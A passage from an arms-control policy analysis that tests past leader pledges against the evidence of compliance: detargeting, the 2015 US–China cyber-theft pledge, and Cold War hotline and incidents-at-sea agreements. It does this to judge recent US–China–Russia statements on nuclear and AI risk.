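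The January statement didn't prevent nuclear threats. Its wording didn't rule them out either, because a government can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten one to keep others from intervening. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but fear of retaliation could explain that even without the declaration.

The sentence gave other governments language they could quote. After Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, the White House reported that they had repeated it and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Xi could therefore distance himself from Russian threats in words that Putin had already accepted. It is much harder to establish whether this affected Putin's decisions.

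When the three presidents met in Shenzhen, New START had expired, and the United States and China had not held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control for three years. Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The first three cover United Nations reform, supplies of refined petroleum and the powers of the International Criminal Court. The fourth contains the nuclear sentence and a promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

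Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), which appeared the day before, offers a fair standard for judging the result because its author, Isabelle Williams, had advised readers to keep their expectations modest. She listed five outcomes that would be productive:

- All three countries would commit to meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, and agree on senior-level channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk.
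- Each would review its own nuclear systems for dangers that AI might create.
- The United States and China would improve their political and military crisis communications.
- They would also start talks on giving each other notice of ballistic missile tests.
- The United States would hold dialogues on strategic stability with both Russia and China.

The declaration comes close only to the last. The first would have added Russia to the Lima statement, but the declaration doesn't mention AI. The leaders did discuss the risks of AI, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster Nova.

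At his news conference afterwards, Putin conceded that the declaration's aims were modest and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to a Reuters paraphrase in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Nova reported the remark in similar terms. Putin also said the three leaders had reached mutual understanding, if not agreement, on several important subjects, according to a reprint of the news conference in Zavtra, a Russian newspaper.

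Putin's remark covered the whole declaration, including its points on fuel and UN reform, so it would be unfair to read it as permission to fight a nuclear war. It was also accurate, because the declaration, like the 1985 and 2022 statements, was a political commitment that nobody could force a government to keep. But leaders don't usually point this out on the day they issue a text, and doing so made it easier for any of the three governments to treat the promised dialogue as optional.

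Some signs were modestly encouraging. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will join arms control talks. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said that coordination would continue at working level. However, Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would want the United States to give up 2,000 nuclear weapons in return for halting their own build-up, which he called hard to do. The shared sentence does not settle that disagreement. Hilotin (2026) also pointed out in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that the presidents did not say when, where or at what level their officials would meet.

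### How to stop aiming a missile

In practice, detargeting a missile means changing a setting in its computers. It sounds more concrete than a statement about nuclear war because it refers to a physical machine.

A ballistic missile's guidance computer steers it towards a location, so the missile doesn't have to point at its target like a gun. The weapon system's computers store several possible targets or sets of targets. According to a White House statement (1994), American missiles on alert had usually been set to targets from actual war plans. After the change, three of the four American types (Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper) would contain no targeting information from day to day. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance system aligned, so crews would set it to an area of open ocean.

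Russia detargeted its missiles by erasing their targeting programs and loading so-called "zero flight missions", according to the Jamestown Foundation. The Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer suspected that there was little to erase, in which case detargeting changed almost nothing on the Russian side. In The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, he reasoned that Soviet planners had prepared for wars with four different nuclear powers and needed flexibility, so their missiles apparently received targets along with the launch order.

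The change was also easy to undo. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, called the US–Russian pledge symbolic because the wartime targets stayed in computer memory. The White House's claim that the missiles held no targets could still be true if the coordinates were stored only in the launch equipment.

An American official told reporters on the day of the announcement that retargeting would take minutes, and FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* puts the time at "seconds to minutes". General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, said on American television in 1995 that he could retarget and launch most of them from his war room in minutes. A Russian admiral said retargeting missiles on submarines at sea would take an hour.

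These delays are short even for a nuclear crisis. Brookings describes launch procedures that had to be finished within fifteen to thirty minutes of a warning, with perhaps three or four minutes to assess the attack and another three or four for leaders to decide. Several years after the detargeting deadline, it estimated that the United States could still launch about 2,700 strategic warheads, and Russia about 2,100, within minutes of an order.

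Satellites can't observe where a missile is targeted, because one set to the middle of the Atlantic looks the same from above as one set to Chicago. An inspector who could read the missile's computer would learn things no government wants a rival to know. The findings would also be out of date almost at once, since the crew could reload a target after the inspector left.

Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official in the Russian Foreign Ministry, thought verification was difficult but possible. In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, he described tamper-proof tags on each missile's computer that would report by satellite to a monitoring centre in the other country. He conceded that the tags would hardly work on submerged submarines. Even on land, they would give only a few minutes' notice of retargeting, and a faulty tag could cause a false alarm.

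According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994), the United States and Russia would not verify each other's measures. When a reporter asked whether the Russians had objected to verification, an official replied that the issue "didn't really come up". The United States had only Russia's word that the Russian measures were comparable.

A promise can have practical effects even without verification. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia withdrew most of their short-range nuclear weapons from deployment through parallel promises that included no inspections. The United States also took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert by removing the launch keys from their control posts and fitting pins in the silos to block ignition. Crews would have had to visit the silos to reverse those steps, whereas reversing detargeting took only new instructions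 to a computer.

Detargeting had one plausible safety benefit. If a technical fault launched a missile, it would be much better for the missile to fall in the sea than on its wartime target. Felgenhauer accepted this, though he called the pledge "a very small comfort". The size of the benefit depends on how likely such a fault was and on whether Russian software would have sent an untargeted missile somewhere harmless. A rogue crew might still have been able to select a stored target.

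Detargeting also could not prevent a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm, since a leader who believed an attack was coming would order crews to restore the targets. In January 1995, eight months after the detargeting deadline, Russian operators mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a possible attack. The false alarm activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase, put him in an emergency conference with his advisers, and sent an alert to missile control posts. As in Nebraska in 1980, people had to recognise the mistake in time.

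### What came after the pledges

Yeltsin and Bill Clinton made the first of the pledges in their Moscow Declaration of 14 January 1994. They promised to order their strategic missiles detargeted by 30 May and said their countries would no longer operate nuclear forces "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1994).

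The best-supported political benefit was the detailed discussion that took place before the announcement. Defence officials from both countries had spent months discussing strategic stability, and while preparing the pledge they told each other in detail how they would detarget their missiles. The American official who briefed reporters found it "astonishing" that Russian generals would talk in such detail. He had an interest in praising the result, but his description of actual meetings is better evidence than a general claim about trust. Kozin's claim that detargeting would reduce constant psychological pressure is harder to test.

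There is little evidence from the following years that the pledge improved negotiations. In another joint statement in September 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin cited detargeting as an important step, but in November 1995 Russia cut off talks on exchanging information about warheads and nuclear material. START II, which the two countries had signed a year before the Moscow Declaration, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but the Russian parliament did not ratify it until 2000, and then only with conditions. It never entered into force. By the summer of 1998 the Carnegie Endowment expected Clinton and Yeltsin to "politely ignore the pact" at their summit. These events do not show whether relations would have been worse without the pledge.

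Other governments copied the idea, including Britain, which detargeted its missiles unilaterally. In May 1997, Yeltsin surprised a meeting in Paris by announcing that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports that his aides quickly corrected this to a promise to stop aiming the missiles at those countries. Removing the warheads would have been a major disarmament step, but the corrected promise required only a change of settings. The Jamestown Foundation pointed out that the promise was new only for NATO members without nuclear weapons, because Russia had already made it to the others.

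China and Russia made their targeting pledge in September 1994 and combined it with a promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. The no-first-use promise was a larger concession for Russia than for China, because Russia had dropped its general no-first-use policy the year before. This pledge had the clearest later result of the three, as the two governments wrote both promises into a binding friendship treaty in 2001. This shows that a political commitment can become a legal one, though the two countries were growing closer for many other reasons and the treaty made the promises no easier to verify.

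The United States and China took longer to agree on a mutual pledge. China had turned down an earlier offer from Clinton, but he and President Jiang Zemin announced one in Beijing in June 1998. It did not include the no-first-use promise that China had received from Russia. It probably changed even less than the Russian one because, as Brookings noted, China apparently kept its nuclear forces essentially off alert. The pledge also did little to protect the relationship from a crisis. Less than a year later, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in what Washington called a mistake, and China suspended military contacts and arms control talks with the United States.

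In January 2022 the five powers reaffirmed their detargeting statements alongside the sentence about nuclear war. The pledges had been official policy for decades, but they are so easy to keep that their long duration is weak evidence of restraint.

Clinton and Yeltsin also signed a much more demanding agreement with Ukraine on 14 January 1994. It required Ukraine to remove 460 warheads from 46 missiles within ten months and to begin sending warheads to Russia. In return, Ukraine would receive security assurances and compensation, which a $60 million American advance would help fund. Ukraine sent its last strategic warheads to Russia by train in June 1996. Russia later broke the assurances when it seized Crimea and invaded the rest of the country. Unlike the detargeting pledge, the disarmament part of the deal specified numbers, dates and payment, and Russia could count the warheads when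 they arrived.

### Did the pledges give false comfort?

The harshest criticism of detargeting concerned what politicians said about it. Waller (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, told a House subcommittee that he had counted 147 occasions by the end of 1996 on which Clinton or senior officials said that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States. On at least 33 of them, Clinton or Vice President Al Gore said that no nuclear missiles at all were aimed at the country, although China had not yet promised not to target it. One of Clinton's assurances came in his State of the Union address on 24 January 1995, the day before the Norwegian rocket alarm.

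Waller was a critic of the administration and the count is his own, but his quotations show Clinton stating as fact something the United States could not verify. Officials had been much more careful on the day of the Moscow Declaration, when they told reporters that crews could reverse the change in minutes.

It is less clear that these statements did any harm. Waller argued that they made Americans complacent and helped the administration pursue policies he disliked, including its resistance to a national missile defence. He offered no polling on what the public believed, and the administration had other reasons to oppose a national missile defence, including a 1972 treaty with Moscow that restricted such systems. The exaggeration is well documented, but its effect on policy is as speculative as the claim that detargeting improved relations.

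FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* (1998) lists a text on presidential certification of Russian detargeting from the House's work on the annual defence bill in June 1997. Any president would have found it hard to certify detargeting honestly, because no American could observe it.

A politician could easily exaggerate the Lima statement in a similar way, by describing it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear weapons. Voters who believed that would have little reason to ask about the software that warns a president of an attack.

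## The 2015 Obama–Xi pledge on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal business secrets. The promise was narrow, came from the two leaders and created no legal duty, which makes it the closest US–China precedent for the Lima statement. Private security companies could partly measure what followed.

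### What the two presidents promised

On 25 September the White House announced the core of the pledge, that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The same sentence appeared the next day in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). As in Lima, there was no joint text, but according to Glaser and Vitello's *Xi's First State Visit to US* (2016), negotiators had worked out the common language beforehand.

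Xi also made the promise aloud at a news conference with Obama. According to the interpreter's translation in the official transcript, the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi promised that neither government would "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties". This version is broader than the written one because it omits the condition about commercial advantage.

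Much hacking falls outside the pledge's written conditions. A hacker who steals designs without the government's knowledge doesn't break the pledge, and Obama said Xi had told him he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. The pledge also doesn't cover espionage for national security. In June 2015 American officials had blamed China for a huge breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. If Chinese spies took those records for intelligence purposes, the pledge would not have prohibited it. Nor would it have prohibited the foreign spying by American agencies that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

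Some thefts are hard to classify as commercial or military. Navigation technology, for example, could help an army or a manufacturer, and an investigator who discovers the theft usually can't see who ends up using it.

China conceded almost nothing on paper, because it already denied stealing trade secrets. In May 2014 its foreign ministry said in *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014) that the Chinese government and military had never taken part in such theft. Xi repeated the denial in a written interview three days before the pledge, and Fortune's *On Eve of U.S. Visit, Xi Says Market Woes Won't Stop Reforms* (2015) saw no sign of compromise in it. Graham Webster, quoted in Asia Society's *Xi Jinping Offers an Opening*, thought the renewed denials would lead Americans hoping for a deal to expect little or no progress. Obama likewise said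 the United States did not spy for commercial gain.

Both governments were therefore restating declared policy, but Washington believed that China wasn't following its own. If Washington was right, the pledge required a large change in what Chinese hackers did, even though Beijing's declared policy stayed the same. China also gave some ground on principle. Glaser and Vitello report that some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for accepting Obama's distinction between traditional espionage and stealing intellectual property.

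### The pressure before the summit

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Unit 61398 on 31 counts, including economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The alleged victims were five companies and a steelworkers' union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* called these the first charges against a state actor for this type of hacking.

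The prosecutors' examples show what the later pledge was meant to stop. In 2010 the American company Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. According to the indictment, one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for the pipes inside the plants, then took emails between the executives who managed its relationship with the Chinese company. In 2012 another officer and an accomplice allegedly copied thousands of files from the solar panel maker SolarWorld, including its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute. No jury had ruled on these accusations, but they are specific about who would have profited.

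China called the charges fabricated and suspended a US–China working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed him to impose sanctions on foreign hackers and those who profit from their work. At the end of August, The Washington Post reported that his officials were drawing up a list of Chinese companies and individuals to punish. Glaser and Vitello describe the leak as timed to force action before Xi's state visit. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing at about that time and apparently warned that the visit would suffer if China did nothing.

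Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington, where he met American officials from 9 to 12 September, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). One of those officials told the Post that the Chinese had offered "enough of a framework" for the visit to go ahead. The administration held back its sanctions, and Fortune (2015) reported that it did so to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit". Obama did not withdraw the threat of sanctions, and he told reporters at the joint press conference that the question now was whether actions would follow words.

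In return for its promise, China got a smooth state visit and avoided sanctions for the time being. It also had a reason to keep the promise, since Obama could still impose the sanctions later. No comparable threat is known to have preceded the Lima statement.

### What FireEye counted

The best evidence on what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the iSIGHT intelligence unit of FireEye, an American security company. Its analysts used the company's breach investigations, monitoring service and product data to find cases in which hackers had entered a victim's network from outside. They identified 262 such compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, by 72 groups that they suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Of the compromises, 182 affected networks in the United States and 80 affected networks in 25 other countries or territories.

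FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) cites more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, both from FireEye's monthly chart. The chart shows "active" compromises, so it probably counts a long intrusion in every month it lasted. It would then measure how many networks the hackers were inside at a given time, not how many they had newly entered.

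The pledge came late in this decline:

| When | What governments did | What FireEye observed |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | The United States indicts five PLA officers | More than 70 active intrusions in April |
| Mid-2014 | The United States charges a Chinese businessman over stolen aircraft designs | The decline begins |
| August–September 2015 | Washington threatens sanctions; Meng negotiates | A further drop before Xi's visit |
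| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge | The decline is more than a year old |
| May 2016 | The second round of US–China cyber talks is about to start | Fewer than five active intrusions |

The September 2015 pledge can't have started a fall that began in mid-2014. Negotiations over the pledge may have contributed to the further drop just before the summit, but FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during the visit.

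The intrusions continued after the pledge, with 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan from September 2015 to June 2016. In 2013 FireEye was tracking about 60 to 70 Chinese groups, but that figure isn't quite comparable because it wasn't limited to groups attacking companies in those places. One group spent months inside an American technology company and compressed data on navigation software, probably to steal it. Others entered the networks of four semiconductor-related companies, but FireEye didn't see them remove any data.

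It is hard to say whether these cases broke the pledge, because a hacker who has installed a back door may not have stolen anything yet, and FireEye often couldn't tell whether the Chinese government had directed a group. Private security executives and government advisers told Reuters, in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), that China appeared to be keeping its promise. A senior American official was more careful, saying in a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, that the government was "still doing an assessment".

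### Why the numbers fell

FireEye attributed the decline in Chinese hacking to a mixture of Xi's reforms, public exposure of the hacking and American pressure. It treated the pledge as one event in a longer series of changes. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed.

Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter central control. He took charge of a new body for internet security in February 2014 and placed military cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015. Commanders may have switched hackers from corporate to military targets, which is likely according to The Strategist, an Australian policy publication. Xi's earlier steps came early enough to explain the start of the decline, but the new force was created too late.

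His anti-corruption campaign could have had a similar effect by making it riskier for officers to use military hacking tools to earn money from companies on the side. FireEye expected the crackdown to reduce unauthorised hacking, but documented no case of a commander stopping or punishing anyone for it.

The decline began within months of the American indictments, which makes them a plausible cause. Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry*, a summary of a Washington Post report from late 2015, supports this explanation for the PLA's part of the decline. But officials and analysts also told the Post that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency, was still stealing commercial secrets on a significant scale.

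If the work passed from soldiers to civilian spies, better concealment may explain some of the apparent decline. The Christian Science Monitor reported in early 2016 that another security company, CrowdStrike, had found more evidence of civilian agencies hacking foreign healthcare and technology firms to help China's economy. CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch later said the ministry's hackers were "always better technically than the PLA", according to CyberScoop's *DOJ indictment spotlights China's civilian intel agency*. Replacing careless hackers with careful ones would reduce detected intrusions even if theft stayed the same. FireEye also described a group that switched to harder-to-detect tools after a report exposed one of its favourites in late 2014.

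Another problem, raised by the national security blog emptywheel, is that companies often discover a breach months or years after it starts, so the count for a recent month may rise as investigators find more intrusions. The last counts in FireEye's series could therefore be too low, but this is a weaker explanation for a fall that began two years before publication. The blog also complained that FireEye hadn't shown where the decline took place, so readers couldn't check whether commercial theft had fallen faster than ordinary spying.

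The decline was probably real, at least for the PLA. A company that sells protection against hackers has little commercial reason to report a decline in hacking, and intelligence officials with their own sources reached much the same conclusion. The size of the decline is much less certain. The pledge probably contributed only a small part of it, and that part can't be separated from the effect of the sanctions threat, which produced the pledge. FireEye's Kevin Mandia listed that threat among several causes and said "they all contributed".

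### From compliance to accusations

The two governments did more to follow up on this pledge than on the Lima statement. They agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime, and to set up a hotline for unresolved cases. The first round took place in Washington on 1 and 2 December 2015 and produced guidelines for such requests, plans for a joint exercise and procedures for the hotline. Xinhua reported that the two sides had also discussed the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which it called a criminal case and not the work of a state. The United States did not comment on that claim. A second round followed in June 2016.

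In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the same principle, declaring that no country should steal intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. China had now accepted the principle before a wider audience, but the declaration, like the bilateral pledge, had no means of enforcement.

American officials disagreed from the start about whether China was complying. Bill Evanina, the head of US counterintelligence, said in November 2015 that he had seen "no indication" of a change, while anonymous officials told the Post that the Chinese military had scaled back. In late 2017, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations spoke of concern in the US government about "possible backsliding", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. charges 3 Chinese nationals with hacking corporate networks, stealing trade secrets*.

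The case that prompted his remark involved three hackers from a Chinese internet security company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. charges Chinese hackers with commercial advantage* says the alleged crimes began in 2011 and ended in May 2017, twenty months after the pledge. Because the defendants worked for a company, their conduct would have broken the pledge only if the Chinese government had knowingly supported it.

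In 2018 the US Trade Representative, who oversees American trade policy, published findings on Chinese technology practices under Section 301, a law that allows Washington to retaliate against unfair trade. In one case they describe, from 2012, a Chinese state oil company asked military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies to help it in negotiations. But The Strategist noted that most of the thefts in the findings, including those from Westinghouse and SolarWorld, took place before 2015. The findings are therefore good evidence of China's earlier conduct but much weaker evidence that it broke the pledge.

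The accusations of December 2018 bear more directly on the pledge. The Justice Department charged two Chinese agents over a hacking campaign, according to Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018). The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said that Britain and its allies believed the Chinese government was behind an extensive effort to steal commercial secrets in Europe, Asia and the United States, according to Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*. If so, China was breaking Xi's pledge. In a later case, the Justice Department charged three provincial state security officers with running hackers through a front company, partly to spare Chinese industries the cost of lengthy research.

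Eric Geller reported in Politico that experts believed Chinese theft had dropped significantly after the deal, then returned to its earlier pace as trade tensions rose under Trump. He also reported that the US government had for a while avoided directly accusing China of a breach. The timing suggests that China's restraint depended on the wider relationship. The threat of sanctions can discourage theft only while the other side expects to avoid punishment by behaving well, and a trade war weakens that expectation. But the move to more skilful civilian hackers had begun earlier, so part of the apparent return may have been investigators starting to detect those hackers' thefts.

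FireEye's Christopher Porter told Geller that the agreement "definitely worked" but had created "a narrow norm" that Beijing got around. Both claims are plausible. The pledge did not cover theft of technology with military uses, and experts told Geller that Chinese hackers had expanded into technology with both military and commercial uses. A wider pledge would have covered this technology, but it would also have restricted American spying, which Washington did not want to give up.

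### How outsiders could check

This assessment didn't require China's permission because the evidence was in the victims' computers, and the victims had good reason to call in investigators who could interpret it. In mid-2015, FireEye had 3,100 customers in 67 countries (Weedon, 2015, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Its investigators could compare break-ins and look for clues about who was responsible, such as the language settings in malicious software or the hours the hackers worked. Rival companies and intelligence agencies could then test the conclusions against their own data. Even so, investigators could count break-ins much more easily than they could show who had ordered one or which company had benefited.

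Nuclear command has no known equivalent, because if a government let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons, there would be no foreign victim to notice and call in an investigator.

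## Hotlines and rules for military incidents

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is a procedure, unlike the pledges on nuclear war, missile targeting and hacking, in which leaders promised not to do something. When an AI system causes trouble across the border, an official in one capital is supposed to contact an official in the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several such procedures during the Cold War, but the United States and China have been trying since the 1990s with much poorer results.

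The titles of these agreements don't reliably show whether they were binding. The 1963 hotline memorandum was binding, and the United States published it in its official treaty series as *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (State Department, 1963). The US–China memoranda of 2014 were voluntary.

| Agreement | Legal form | What it set up |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Binding executive agreement | A link for written messages between the two capitals |
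| US–Soviet nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Binding executive agreement | A duty to report certain accidents and warning signals at once |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Binding executive agreement | Rules for ships and aircraft, with a yearly review |
| US–China maritime consultation agreement, 1998 | Binding, with few specific duties | Regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air |
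| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Formal agreement between the defence ministries | A secure line between the two ministries |
| US–China memoranda, 2014 | Non-binding | Notice of major military activities, and rules of behaviour for encounters |

### The hotline and the nuclear accidents agreement

The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone line. Moscow sent messages in Russian and Washington in English, so each side could choose its words in its own language. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to keep the link working continuously, deliver messages promptly to its head of government, and designate an agency responsible for both. A radio circuit backed up the cable. The United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines, but each government prepared the key tapes for its own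 messages, so presumably neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere.

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward". According to War on the Rocks, American leaders used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the US election. These messages reached the other side when relations were bad, though nobody can show that they prevented a war.

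In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The same applied to unidentified objects picked up by missile warning systems and to signs of interference with those systems. Each also agreed to give advance notice of missile tests that would go beyond its territory towards the other. It is hard to judge how well this worked, because a lack of known reports could mean either that few such events happened or that governments kept quiet about them.

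In 1987 Washington and Moscow added permanent nuclear risk reduction centres inside the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. They extended the centres' work to cyber crises in 2013, which set a precedent for using a nuclear channel to discuss software.

### Incidents at sea

Incidents at sea were more frequent than crises between presidents. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. *Incidents‐At‐Sea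 Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* (Smith) attributes this speed to the practical subject and the lack of political attention.

The two countries signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Its main rules, which the Federation of American Scientists and Pedrozo both summarise, are specific enough for a captain to use:

- Ships near each other must "remain well clear" to avoid a collision, and must not manoeuvre in a way that disrupts the other side's formation.
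- A ship watching another must keep a safe distance and must not embarrass or endanger it.
- Crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto their bridges.
- Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution, especially when a ship is launching or recovering planes, and must not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships in sight of each other must use recognised international signals, or others the two sides have agreed on, to show what they are doing.

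The signals let officers without a common language warn each other about a turn or a submerged submarine. Each navy must also give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies. The agreement doesn't limit the number of ships on either side.

Once a year, officers from both navies meet to review the past year's incidents. The first review led to a protocol in 1973 that also banned mock attacks on non-military ships. The 1980 review was due a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the United States had also accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents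 Sea. American admirals considered postponing the review in protest. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that postponing it might let the Soviets claim the United States had breached the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow as planned. Their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans declined the more lavish entertainment.

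### How good the evidence is

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement, but he takes these figures from another author and doesn't explain what counted as an incident. There is more support for a decline in general. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports a substantial drop over the first decade.

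The agreement may not explain the whole decline. Redden and Saunders (2012) note in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that incidents at sea had already dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, without an agreement, before rising again in 1970. The agreement also came during détente, when both governments wanted calmer relations. Incidents also continued after it was signed. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book, Bogart mentions more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. At forty a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have reached that total in about eight years, so either the rate kept falling or the two counts use different definitions.

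The reviews provide better evidence that the agreement reduced incidents. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the United States changed its procedures. Lehman favoured confronting the Soviet navy and had little reason to flatter it, and his account explains how the agreement could have worked. The 1973 war provides some further evidence, because nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident, though that could have been luck in a single crisis.

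The navies still clashed in 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea. The American ships were asserting a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union considered its own. Rules for encounters were little help because the Soviet Union thought the ships shouldn't be there at all.

### The collision of April 2001

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It provided for meetings but lacked the detailed rules of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. Redden and Saunders write that the Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out safe procedures, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military issues. The two countries also set up a telephone line between their presidents in 1998.

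On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The fighter's pilot died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield, and China held the 24 people on board for 11 days.

Darryl Johnson, who handled the crisis at the State Department, described it in an oral history, ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). The US ambassador in Beijing asked for a meeting at the Foreign Ministry as soon as he heard, but it was a Sunday morning and he could not find anyone in the senior leadership. Johnson later heard that most of them were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. An assistant minister met the ambassador at seven that evening. The ministry then promised access to the crew, but officers on Hainan kept American diplomats waiting until late on 3 April.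 Johnson concluded that the Foreign Ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the military. When President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, the talks virtually stopped, because he had not delegated the matter to anyone.

The Americans never established whether the airfield had received the EP-3's distress call. The two sides spent much of the remaining time arguing over an apology, which China demanded and the United States refused. They settled on a letter in which the United States said it was sorry about the pilot's death and sorry that the base had not received the call.

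The 1998 channels contributed little after the aircraft collision of April 2001. President George W. Bush made his appeals in public statements. The Pentagon suggested that the maritime agreement, which the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) described as "a loose framework to talk", might provide a basis for discussing the collision. The two militaries held a special meeting about it in Guam in September, according to Pedrozo, five months after the crew had gone home.

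### Suspended meetings and an unanswered call

The defence telephone link took years to negotiate. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call in April 2008, congratulating his Chinese counterpart on a promotion (DVIDS, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008). The 2014 memoranda gave the two militaries rules of behaviour for encounters, and a 2015 annex was meant to make crisis calls on the telephone link routine. The annex commits both sides to "sustained channels of communication" (copy held by the USC US-China Institute).

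China treated that commitment as conditional. On 5 August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and the maritime safety meetings. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists these three cancellations first and does not include the telephone link. But on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, and the Pentagon said Beijing declined. China's defence ministry replied that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

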